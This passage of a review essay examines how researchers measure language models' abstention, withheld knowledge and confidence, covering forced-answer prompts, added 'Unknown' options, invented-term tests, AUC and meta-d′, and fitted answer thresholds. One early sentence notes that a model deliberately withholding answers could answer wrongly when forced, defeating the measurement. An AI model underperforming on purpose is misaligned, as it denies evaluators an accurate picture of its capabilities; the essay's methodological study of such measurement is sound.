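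A single reply per question gives a noisy measurement. Calderon and colleagues took eight replies to each question and counted it as answered correctly if more than half of the gradable ones were right. Resampling their data showed that eight replies were enough to estimate the overall share of correctly answered questions to within about half a percentage point. The result for any single question is less reliable. On a true/false question, a model that guesses at random each time will be right in at least five of eight replies 36% of the time. Requiring all eight to be right cuts this to 0.4%, though it doesn't help if the model makes the same lucky guess every time. For multiple-choice questions, Calderon and colleagues also shuffled the options so that the right answer appeared in each position equally often, which keeps a preference for option A, for example, from being mistaken for knowledge.

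Testers can also check what a model knows by rewording the question. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that copied Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Other researchers have found models sensitive to wording, so this result may partly reflect how carefully Calderon and colleagues had removed ambiguity from their questions. Where wording does matter, the tester has to decide whether the model must answer correctly under every wording or just one. One success shows that the answer is accessible under some wording. But a model that abstains in the free run is withholding knowledge only if it could have answered the question as worded there.

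The hardest part is forcing an answer without changing the task. Pan and colleagues place ten worked examples before each question. In the most cautious version of their free prompt, six of the examples end in "UNANSWERED", and the instruction tells the model to prefer admitting ignorance to risking a wrong answer. In the forced prompt, the instruction tells the model to always answer, and the examples end in answers such as a name or a year. The rest of the prompt stays the same, and they count any remaining abstention as wrong.

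To check that the prompts changed only willingness to answer, Pan and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered under both of two prompts and compared the grades. The grades agreed more than 90% of the time, including when one of the prompts forced the model to answer. This is reassuring, but the check can't cover the questions the model declined, which matter most, because they have no unforced answer to compare.

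No wording of the prompt helps if a model deliberately withholds answers, because it can give a wrong answer when forced to respond. The comparison then gives at best a lower bound on what the model knows.

### What an added "Unknown" option does

The way a test offers abstention can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 500 questions from each of two logic tests, FLD and FOLIO. Each question lists some facts and asks whether a conclusion is true or false, with the correct answers split evenly between the two. They then repeated the questions with a third option, "Unknown" in FLD and "Uncertain" in FOLIO.

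| Model | Test | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with it | Chose the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average the models chose the new option 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues also added "Unknown" as a fifth option to 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, covering science, medicine, general academic subjects and logical reasoning. On these questions the models chose it only 0.2–7.4% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

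To see how much the models had withheld, Ling and colleagues reran the true/false questions that the models had answered "Unknown", this time requiring them to choose true or false. The models got 66.1% right, where guessing would give 50%. Correcting for guessing gives 2 × 0.661 − 1 = 0.32, so the models knew the answers to about a third of the questions they had declined, or 11% of all the true/false questions. The share of declined questions they knew ranged from about 5% to 67% across models and tests. GPT-5.4-nano got 52.5% right on FLD in the rerun, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

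The 32% may well be too high, though Ling and colleagues call it a strict lower bound, because their rerun gave the model a second attempt and a strong hint that "Unknown" was wrong. Besides removing an option, they continued the earlier conversation, told the model to pay more attention and avoid mistakes, and said that the question "can be reasoned out".

The original run without the option, which had no such hint, suggests a lower figure. When "Unknown" was added, the models declined 34.5% of the questions, and the share they answered correctly fell by 19.8 percentage points. If overall accuracy on the remaining questions didn't change, the models had originally got about 57% of the declined questions right (19.8/34.5), which implies that they knew the answers to only about 15% of them. The two ways of forcing an answer to the same questions give estimates that differ by a factor of two.

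Either figure may include correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. In one FOLIO question, the premises imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, and the conclusion is that he is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone and chose "Uncertain". When it had only two options, it chose "false", which is correct. But its reasoning had shown only that the conclusion doesn't follow, and it missed that Jack can't be a phone because he is human. A model that treats "not proved" as "false" will get many such questions right without solving them.

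Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the question was too difficult for them or because the information given was insufficient to determine any answer. The models selected insufficient information in 94.6–100% of cases. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of introspection, since the models could often answer when "Unknown" was removed as an option.

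A simpler explanation is that the models were being consistent. The prompt with the extra option asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined given the facts". In a logic test, "undetermined" is a specific claim about the facts, and a model that makes this claim by mistake will naturally repeat it when asked for its reasons. On 600 further questions where "Unknown" was the correct answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time, so they were using the option somewhat selectively. Many of their "abstentions" on the other questions may be ordinary errors of logic.

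The same wording complicates another of the study's findings. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often, within 6.2 points. They conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever its label. But the instruction still mentioned "undetermined", so the models could easily infer what the odd word stood for. One wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The prompt for the four-option tests didn't mention "undetermined", which may partly explain why "Unknown" had so little effect there.

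The effect may be larger or smaller in the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues used copies hosted by a partner company and say that these perform very differently from the public versions.

Other evidence supports the broader point that the abstention rate depends on the format. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answers from some reading-comprehension questions and tested eleven models with and without a printed "none" option. The option made every model less likely to give a false answer when no right answer remained, but it also made ten of the eleven more likely to abstain when they should have answered.

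### Questions with no right answer

Questions with no right answer can test whether a model abstains when it should, although the forced-free comparison is uninformative for them because every forced answer is wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asks 194 questions about Arctic science in two versions, one that includes the right answer among the options and one that replaces it with another wrong answer. Both versions let the model abstain, but abstaining is correct only in the second. Comparing the two separates models that recognise a missing answer from those that simply abstain often.

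A model that knows the right answer won't necessarily reject the wrong ones. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and told models that a wrong choice would lose them a point. The models still chose wrong options on some questions they had previously solved reliably.

When a question is about an invented subject, the correct response is to abstain. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A term missing from that collection could still be in use, and a web search on a sample suggested that 4.6% do exist, but removing these didn't change the findings.

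Jung and Gonen count any reply that doesn't abstain as a hallucination, so their hallucination rate is a share of all questions, unlike Artificial Analysis' rate. They tested six open models on the full set and 17 more on parts of it. The six models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether the invented thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. So for roughly one invention in six, a model would deny that the thing exists if asked directly, but explain it if asked what it means. Newer models show the same pattern. On a sample of invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated 6% of the time when asked whether they existed and 42% when asked what they meant.

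Since no model can know anything about an invented term, K is zero and the share of wrong answers equals F. PhantomBench therefore measures F in a single run, with no guessing correction. It can't measure knowledge, withheld or otherwise, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect score. Jung and Gonen checked for this by also asking about common real concepts. Three of the models that abstained most on invented terms, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their success may come from general caution.

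It is also uncertain how far F for invented terms applies to real questions. Across combinations of model, question type and subject, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated strongly with those on rare real concepts (0.78) but weakly with those on common ones (0.31). PhantomBench is therefore a fair guide to how models treat unfamiliar names, but a weaker guide to how they treat questions such as where Oasis first played, when the name is familiar and the model may lack only the detail.

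A reply that abstains can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false claims in 11. For instance, Qwen 3 8B correctly answered that it knew of no "Delta Air train crash", a made-up event, but then invented a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that briefly grounded a Delta plane.

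## Measuring how well confidence tells right answers from wrong ones

The forced-free comparison counts the right answers a model withheld, but it doesn't show whether the model could have given them without also giving more wrong ones. A model that answers only above a confidence threshold in effect ranks its answers by confidence and withholds those below the threshold. If right and wrong answers are mixed together in that ranking, no threshold will separate them.

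Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the best result that any sorting can achieve. Let a be the model's forced accuracy and q the share of questions it answers. If every right answer ranked above every wrong one, accuracy on the answered questions would be

100% if q ≤ a

a / q if q > a

Models A and D from the first section both get 60 of 100 questions right when forced to answer them all. If either model's confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer 60 questions without error. A answers 60 and gets 48 of them right (80%). D's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its accuracy stays at about 60% however few questions it answers.

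### Calibration and discrimination

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) imagines two models, here called X and Y. X reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% right. Y gets 80% right and reports 95% confidence in its right answers and 60% in its wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. X is perfectly calibrated, so it scores 0. Y is overconfident, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 80%. The 80% of answers to which Y gives 95% confidence are all right, a gap of 5 points. The 20% to which it gives 60% confidence are all wrong, a gap of 60 points. Y's score is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 points.

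Yet Y is more useful to anyone deciding which answers to trust. Its users can accept every answer marked 95% and discard every answer marked 60%, while X's users cannot tell which tenth of its answers is wrong. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, compares confidence like X's to that of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day.

Y's fault is also easier to repair. If a developer replaces 95% with 100% and 60% with 0%, Y becomes perfectly calibrated. Relabelling can't help X, because X gives every answer the same confidence. More generally, Rabanser and Papernot point out that rescaling confidence rarely changes the order of the answers, so it does little to improve abstention. Calibration still matters when a user sets the threshold as a probability, such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure".

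Some tests use the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better. X scores 0.090 and Y scores 0.074, so Y has the better score despite being less accurate and worse calibrated. The score combines accuracy, calibration and discrimination, so it is a poor way to measure them separately.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use it to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The evidence for that is thin, since the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the supposedly best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, both score 0.103. The bottom of the table is more telling. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 that a model would get by picking options at random and always reporting 25%.

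### Where the confidence score comes from

Testers can get a confidence score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from the model's own statement, or from agreement between repeated answers.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 90%, a two-token answer scores 81% and a ten-token answer 35%. Averaging the log-probabilities, as Cacioli does, removes this penalty. Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, which is one reason testers often just ask the model how sure it is. Asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree also works with any model, but it takes more computation, and a misconception that the model repeats every time will be mistaken for knowledge.

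These scores are not interchangeable. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. Twenty of the models had also taken a test that asked them, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Across those twenty, the rank correlation between AUCs on the two tests was zero. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its right answers on the keep-or-withdraw test, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had a respectable AUC of 0.77. The two tests also used different questions, so the difference in format may not fully explain these results.

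### AUC, meta-d′ and information

AUC, the simplest measure of discrimination, is 1 for Y. It is 0.5 for X because ties count as half. AUC requires no assumption about bell curves, but it depends on how hard the task is, since easier tasks tend to give clearer evidence about which answers are right.

Psychologists developed meta-d′ to correct for this in tasks with two choices, such as judging whether a sentence comes from speech or writing. Here, d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of sentence apart. In signal detection theory, an ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its judgements, so its d′ determines how well its confidence ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings. If meta-d′ divided by d′ is 1, the ratings use all the evidence that went into the judgements.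 A lower ratio means that some of that evidence was lost.

Servajean and Servajean measured this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they were spoken or written, and whether they were missing a "the". The ratios were between about 0.65 and 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUC did, rising and falling with d′. Someone who looked only at AUC would have mistaken easier tasks for better self-judgment by these models. The ratio has known flaws, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, which compares measures used in human research, finds no alternative that clearly outperforms it.

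The method doesn't work on open questions. When a model has to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk, it isn't choosing between two alternatives, so there is no task d′ to divide by. A tester can instead treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but Cacioli explains that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. In Cacioli's data, the small differences from 1 mostly reflected the unequal widths of the two confidence curves. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) note in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* that people answering knowledge questions are often either nearly certain or just guessing, so confidence on these questions may not follow bell curves.

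Dayan proposed a measure that needs neither bell curves nor two choices. If a share p of the answers is right, the uncertainty about whether any one answer is right is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in bits. Knowing the model's confidence reduces this uncertainty. The information measure is the reduction as a share of the original entropy:

(H − average entropy once confidence is known) / H

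The measure is the share of the entropy in whether answers are right that is removed by knowing the confidence. It is 0 if confidence removes none of the entropy and 1 if it removes all of it, and most real cases are much nearer 0. In an example from Dayan's paper, a person judged the tilt of a striped patch 998 times and was right 855 times, which gives an entropy of 0.593 bits. The person was right 415 times out of 420 (99%) when confident and 440 times out of 578 (76%) when not. Knowing the confidence lowers the average entropy to 0.499 bits, a reduction of 0.094 bits, or 16%. A value as low as 0.16 can therefore accompany a large difference in accuracy between confident answers and the rest.

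Scores on this measure are not comparable between two-choice tests and open questions. In a two-choice test, anyone who knows that an answer is wrong can switch to the other one, which limits how informative low confidence can be. It follows from Meyen and colleagues' analysis that the measure can't exceed about 0.32 when the two options are equally likely and accuracy is 70%. Open questions don't have this limit, because someone who knows that "Blur" is wrong may still not know that the right answer is "Oasis".

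### Four small models

Cacioli applied the information measure to four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in total. These are the corrected results at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUC, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
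|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

More accurate models did not have more informative confidence. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. Four models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they do show that one model can answer more questions correctly than another while its confidence is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

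Changing the temperature within a model gave a similar result. Raising it lowered accuracy in all four models, but between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 the information measure changed by no more than 0.027 in three of them. In Llama-3-Base it changed by 0.103, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. This separates discrimination from accuracy but not from knowledge, because temperature changes which answer a model gives without changing what it has stored.

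Cacioli also calculated how much each model's accuracy would rise if it answered only the half of the TriviaQA questions on which it was most confident. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3-Instruct, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2. The information measure ranked the four models in the same order as their gains, but two unrelated rankings of four models would agree perfectly one time in 24. AUC produced the same order, so the study gives no practical reason to prefer the more complicated measure.

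The agreement also depends on measuring the gain in percentage points. By Rabanser and Papernot's formula, a perfect ranking would have taken Llama-3-Base to 95.6% and Llama-3-Instruct to 100%. Llama-3-Base therefore achieved 55% of its possible gain and Llama-3-Instruct 59%, so measuring the gain as a share of what was possible swaps the top two.

### How a grading error produced a finding

Earlier versions of Cacioli's study reported that the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was. Mistral, then the least accurate model, had the most informative confidence, and Gemma-2, the most accurate, had the least informative. This finding came largely from the automatic grader.

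The grader accepted an answer if it matched or closely resembled a listed answer. It would accept "Oasis" but could reject "The band that played its first gig there was Oasis". People checked 1,200 grades and found that the grader had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because some models are wordier than others. Cacioli then changed the grader to accept any reply that contained a listed answer. Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, its information score fell from 0.328 to 0.206, and the perfect opposition disappeared.

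Grading errors can distort AUC as well as accuracy. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors unrelated to confidence only pull AUC towards 0.5. Errors related to confidence can raise or lower it. For example, if longer answers tend to have lower confidence and the grader wrongly rejects long answers, confidence will appear to predict errors that the model never made.

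Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders on four models and found that the choice of grader changed which confidence scores looked best. Answer length did about as well as real confidence scores when graders compared wording, but it came last when language models did the grading. Language models also agreed most closely with human graders, though Santilli and colleagues still advise checking them against human graders on each new task.

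For such a check, testers should have people grade a sample of every model's answers, both confident and unconfident, because an overall error rate doesn't show where the grader's errors fall. A grader that is wrong on 10% of answers may do little harm if its errors are spread evenly, but a lot if they fall mostly on one model's long, hesitant replies. Even Cacioli's improved grader makes uneven errors. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4, so the order in the table could change again.

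Errors in reading the confidence score can distort the results just as much. In the first version of the *Atlas*, GPT-oss-120B seemed barely able to recognise its errors, with an AUC of 0.53. But the software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers because it couldn't find a number in the reply. On the 518 answers with a genuine confidence score, the AUC was 0.80.

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a broad survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), repeats now-withdrawn results from the version of Cacioli's study that applied meta-d′ to open questions.

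### Stated confidence and rating scales

When models state their confidence as a number, they use few of the numbers available. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about academic subjects, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often, for 42% of its answers.

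Even the strictest threshold would let through the 68% of answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated at 100, and its confidence scores can't help identify the errors among them. But using more distinct confidence values doesn't guarantee better discrimination. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested small models as graders of students' work. Gemini Lite used three confidence values and had an AUC of 0.68. Claude Haiku used 13 and reached 0.86, but GPT Nano used 36 and reached only 0.76.

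Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave better results than 0 to 100 for every model they compared. GPT-5.2's calibration error, for example, fell from 0.08 to 0.05. It is less certain that discrimination also improved. Their main evidence is a version of meta-d′ calculated from right and wrong answers, the use that Cacioli warns against. This measure also depends on a fixed cut-off, such as 90% of the scale. Only one value lies above that cut-off on a scale from 0 to 10, two on a scale from 0 to 20, and ten on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the apparent advantage may therefore come from where the numbers the models choose most often fall relative to the cut-off. Comparing AUC across the scales would avoid this problem.

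Unusual scales are riskier. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 3 and 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell well outside the range.

### From small models to current ones

The numbers for Cacioli's four models don't carry over to current models, which are far more accurate and often don't provide token probabilities. The broader finding, that accuracy and discrimination don't rise together, has more support. In the *Atlas*, AUC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, below the smaller GPT-oss-20B at 0.79. In Anthropic's Opus line, AUC rose from 0.71 in version 4.1 to 0.80 in version 4.5, then stayed flat through 4.7 while accuracy kept improving. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUC of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for the older GPT-4.1-nano and 0.64 for GPT-5-nano, though it used only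 108 trials per model.

Both of Cacioli's studies also found that confidence was less informative in science. For all four small models, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Across the 33 models in the *Atlas*, stated confidence was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones in natural science and formal reasoning, and best in applied and professional subjects.

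A new model can have a higher AUC than its predecessor without being any less confident when it is wrong. Cacioli looked at questions that older models had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had confidently got wrong, but it remained almost as confident in its answers to the rest. Its AUC rose mainly because it made fewer confident errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but it was about 8 points less confident in its answers to the remaining questions.

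Some recent models' confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones well. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which was wrong on 2.7% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence. Solar Decide had an AUC of 0.81 and was wrong on 10.8% of such answers.

As models improve, their discrimination becomes harder to measure because they make fewer errors. GPT-5.5 made none in the 108 medical trials, so its AUC could not be calculated. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna made four errors on the Spanish version of an exam and four on the English version. A 90% confidence threshold withheld three of the four wrong answers in Spanish and all four in English, but also 34 right answers in Spanish and 41 in English. Four errors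 are too few to tell whether this reflects good discrimination or luck, so testers need questions hard enough to make current models err more often.

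## Measuring how sure a model must be before it answers

The number of answers a model withholds depends on its threshold, which is how confident it must be before it answers. A tester has to estimate this threshold indirectly, by finding the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

### Fitting a threshold

The tester first asks every question with no option to abstain and records the model's confidence in each answer. Recording it at this stage matters because the option itself can change the model's probabilities. The tester then asks the same questions with the option, and fits a curve that relates the probability of abstaining to the confidence from the first run. The usual choice is a logistic curve:

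P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bC)))

Here C is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the model's choices. If the model abstains less when it is more confident, b is negative. The curve crosses one half where a + bC = 0, so the threshold is −a/b.

For example, a model with a = 3 and b = −5 has a threshold of 60%. It abstains on 27% of questions when its confidence is 80%, and on 73% when its confidence is 40%. A model with a = 30 and b = −50 has the same threshold, but it almost always answers at 80% and almost always abstains at 40%. We can therefore learn little from a model's threshold without also knowing how steep the curve is.

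### Four models on the same questions

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this method in a four-phase experiment. For the first phase, they turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. Their main measure of confidence was the probability of the option the model chose, rescaled using 1,000 other questions to match how often the model was right. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining.

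The last four rows of this table, apart from the thresholds, follow from the rows above them:

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when forced | 63.7% | 55.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Right when free | 30.0% | 41.6% | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Wrong when free | 13.4% | 31.2% | 4.2% | 16.1% |
| Abstained | 56.6% | 27.2% | 82.0% | 43.8% |
| Right answers lost | 33.7 points | 13.5 points | 53.9 points | 25.7 points |
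| Wrong answers avoided | 22.9 points | 13.7 points | 28.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 69.1% | 57.1% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| Published threshold | 77% | 38% | 74% | 68% |

Abstaining removed more of GPT-4o's right answers than wrong ones. When forced to answer, the model got about 60% of the declined questions right (33.7/56.6), barely below its accuracy on the whole test. Correcting for guessing among four options suggests that it knew the answers to about 46% of the declined questions. Even that may be too high, because some wrong options are easy to rule out. For example, "Golden Gate" is an option in a question about who won an engineering award. If GPT-4o could always eliminate one option, the estimate falls to 39%.

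If each wrong answer subtracted one point, GPT-4o would score 27.4 when forced to answer and 16.6 when free to abstain. Its abstentions improve its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one (33.7/22.9). These figures are approximate because, on 18% of the questions, the option it chose in the first run was no longer its most probable answer in the second.

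GPT-4o's confidence could have helped it choose better which questions to answer. On these questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75. (The main text gives 0.90, apparently for the separate questions used in rescaling.) If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, answering the same number of questions, but choosing those with the highest confidence, would have given an accuracy of about 82% instead of the actual 69.1%.

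The second-phase prompt makes the threshold harder to interpret. It said that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one, and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry". A model that took this warning into account would have reason to be less confident in its answers. If it assumed that one question in five had no correct option, for instance, 77% confidence in the first phase would become about 62% in the second. The fitted threshold can't separate this loss of confidence from a stricter standard for answering.

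GPT-4o's threshold also depends on which other variables the fit includes. The published coefficients for confidence alone are a = 2.746 and b = −4.871, which put the threshold at 56%. The threshold is 77% only in a larger fit that also includes the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and ten numerical summaries of its meaning. Using 56% instead of 77% moves GPT-4o from the highest threshold in the table to the second lowest.

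In both fits, abstention falls gradually as confidence rises. With a threshold of 77% and the published steepness, GPT-4o would still abstain on about 27% of questions when its confidence is 97%.

Confidence was nevertheless by far the best predictor of abstention that Kumaran and colleagues tried for GPT-4o. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of difficulty, the Wikipedia match or any summary of meaning. The researchers also asked each model to rate its own first-phase answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUCs of 0.53–0.60, but adding them to a fit that already included the probabilities improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. In Gemma, activations recorded just before the first-phase answer improved the prediction beyond both measures combined, so the two measures don't fully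 capture what drives the decision.

### Changing abstention from inside the model

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's confidence causes its decision to abstain or is only correlated with it. They tried to change its confidence by altering its activations, a technique called activation steering.

Researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, the probability of its best answer was much higher than that of the abstention option, and on the other 25 the gap was small. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first and called the resulting direction high confidence. They then added this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 new questions.

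Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. At the strongest setting, subtracting the steering direction raised this to 66.5% and adding it lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over the 11 layers analysed. From subtraction to addition, accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. As a share of all questions, right answers rose from about 20% to 50% and wrong answers from 14% to 43%, so only about half of the additional answers were right.

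Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67.1% of the effect on abstention came from a shift of probability between the abstention option and the real answers, which they treat as a change in confidence. They attribute another 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

The evidence for this division is much weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option, abstention, was more probable than every real answer. A shift in probability between abstention and the real answers is therefore nearly the same thing as the decision itself. The steering direction was derived from that same difference in probability, so it may include a general inclination to choose the fifth option as well as confidence in the answer. The experiment shows that this direction controls abstention, but not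 that it works mainly by making Gemma surer of its answers.

### Telling the model which threshold to use

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold in the prompt, varying it from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They told the model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, and to give the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. Otherwise, it was to output 5, which meant requesting advice from an all-knowing "oracle" model.

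They fitted abstention against the stated level and the confidence from the first phase. The fit gives the stated level at which a model with a certain confidence is equally likely to answer or abstain:

stated level = shift + scale × confidence

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. If it were 80% confident, it would answer when the stated level was below 80% and abstain when the level was above 80%.

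| | Scale | Shift | Switching point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 1.0 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |

All four models abstained more as the stated level rose. For a question on which GPT-4o's confidence is 64%, the fitted abstention rate rises from 36% at a stated level of 0% to 93% at 100%. GPT-4o therefore responds strongly to the stated level, but it abstains far too often when that level is low. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated level of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model following the instruction would never abstain at that level. The offer of help from an oracle may have made abstaining more attractive than simply giving no answer.

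The published switching points omit the effect of difficulty, so they apply only to questions that GPT-4o never got right in 20 attempts. On those questions, DeepSeek seems to follow the instruction almost perfectly. On a question of average difficulty, its switching point would be about 96%, which makes it too willing to answer. Gemma's would be about 62%.

The fourth phase also shows why testers should record confidence before they introduce a threshold. GPT-4o's abstention correlated with the stated threshold at 0.63 and with confidence from the first phase at −0.69. With confidence from the fourth phase, the correlation was −0.91, and the stated threshold seemed to have almost no effect of its own (0.11), because GPT-4o's probabilities already reflected the instruction.

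### Models that barely respond to the stakes

Other researchers have told models the penalty for a wrong answer, or the confidence threshold for answering, and found almost no effect on when the models answered. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In their test, RiskEval, the stated penalty for a wrong answer ranges from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one, which should raise the threshold from 9% to 99%.

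The models' stated confidence and their abstention rates changed little as the penalty rose. The next table gives results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by one plus the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score | Score if decisions fit it |
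|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

At these penalties, the threshold for answering is at least 91%. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, so it should have abstained on most questions. But only about a quarter of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. On GPQA, only 0.5% of GPT-5-nano's decisions were consistent.

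Wang and colleagues show that the models would have scored much better if a program had applied the right threshold to their stated confidence. However, on Humanity's Last Exam, none of the ten models would have beaten one that always abstained. Much of the improvement comes from answering fewer questions and doesn't require confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from whatever estimate the model acts on.

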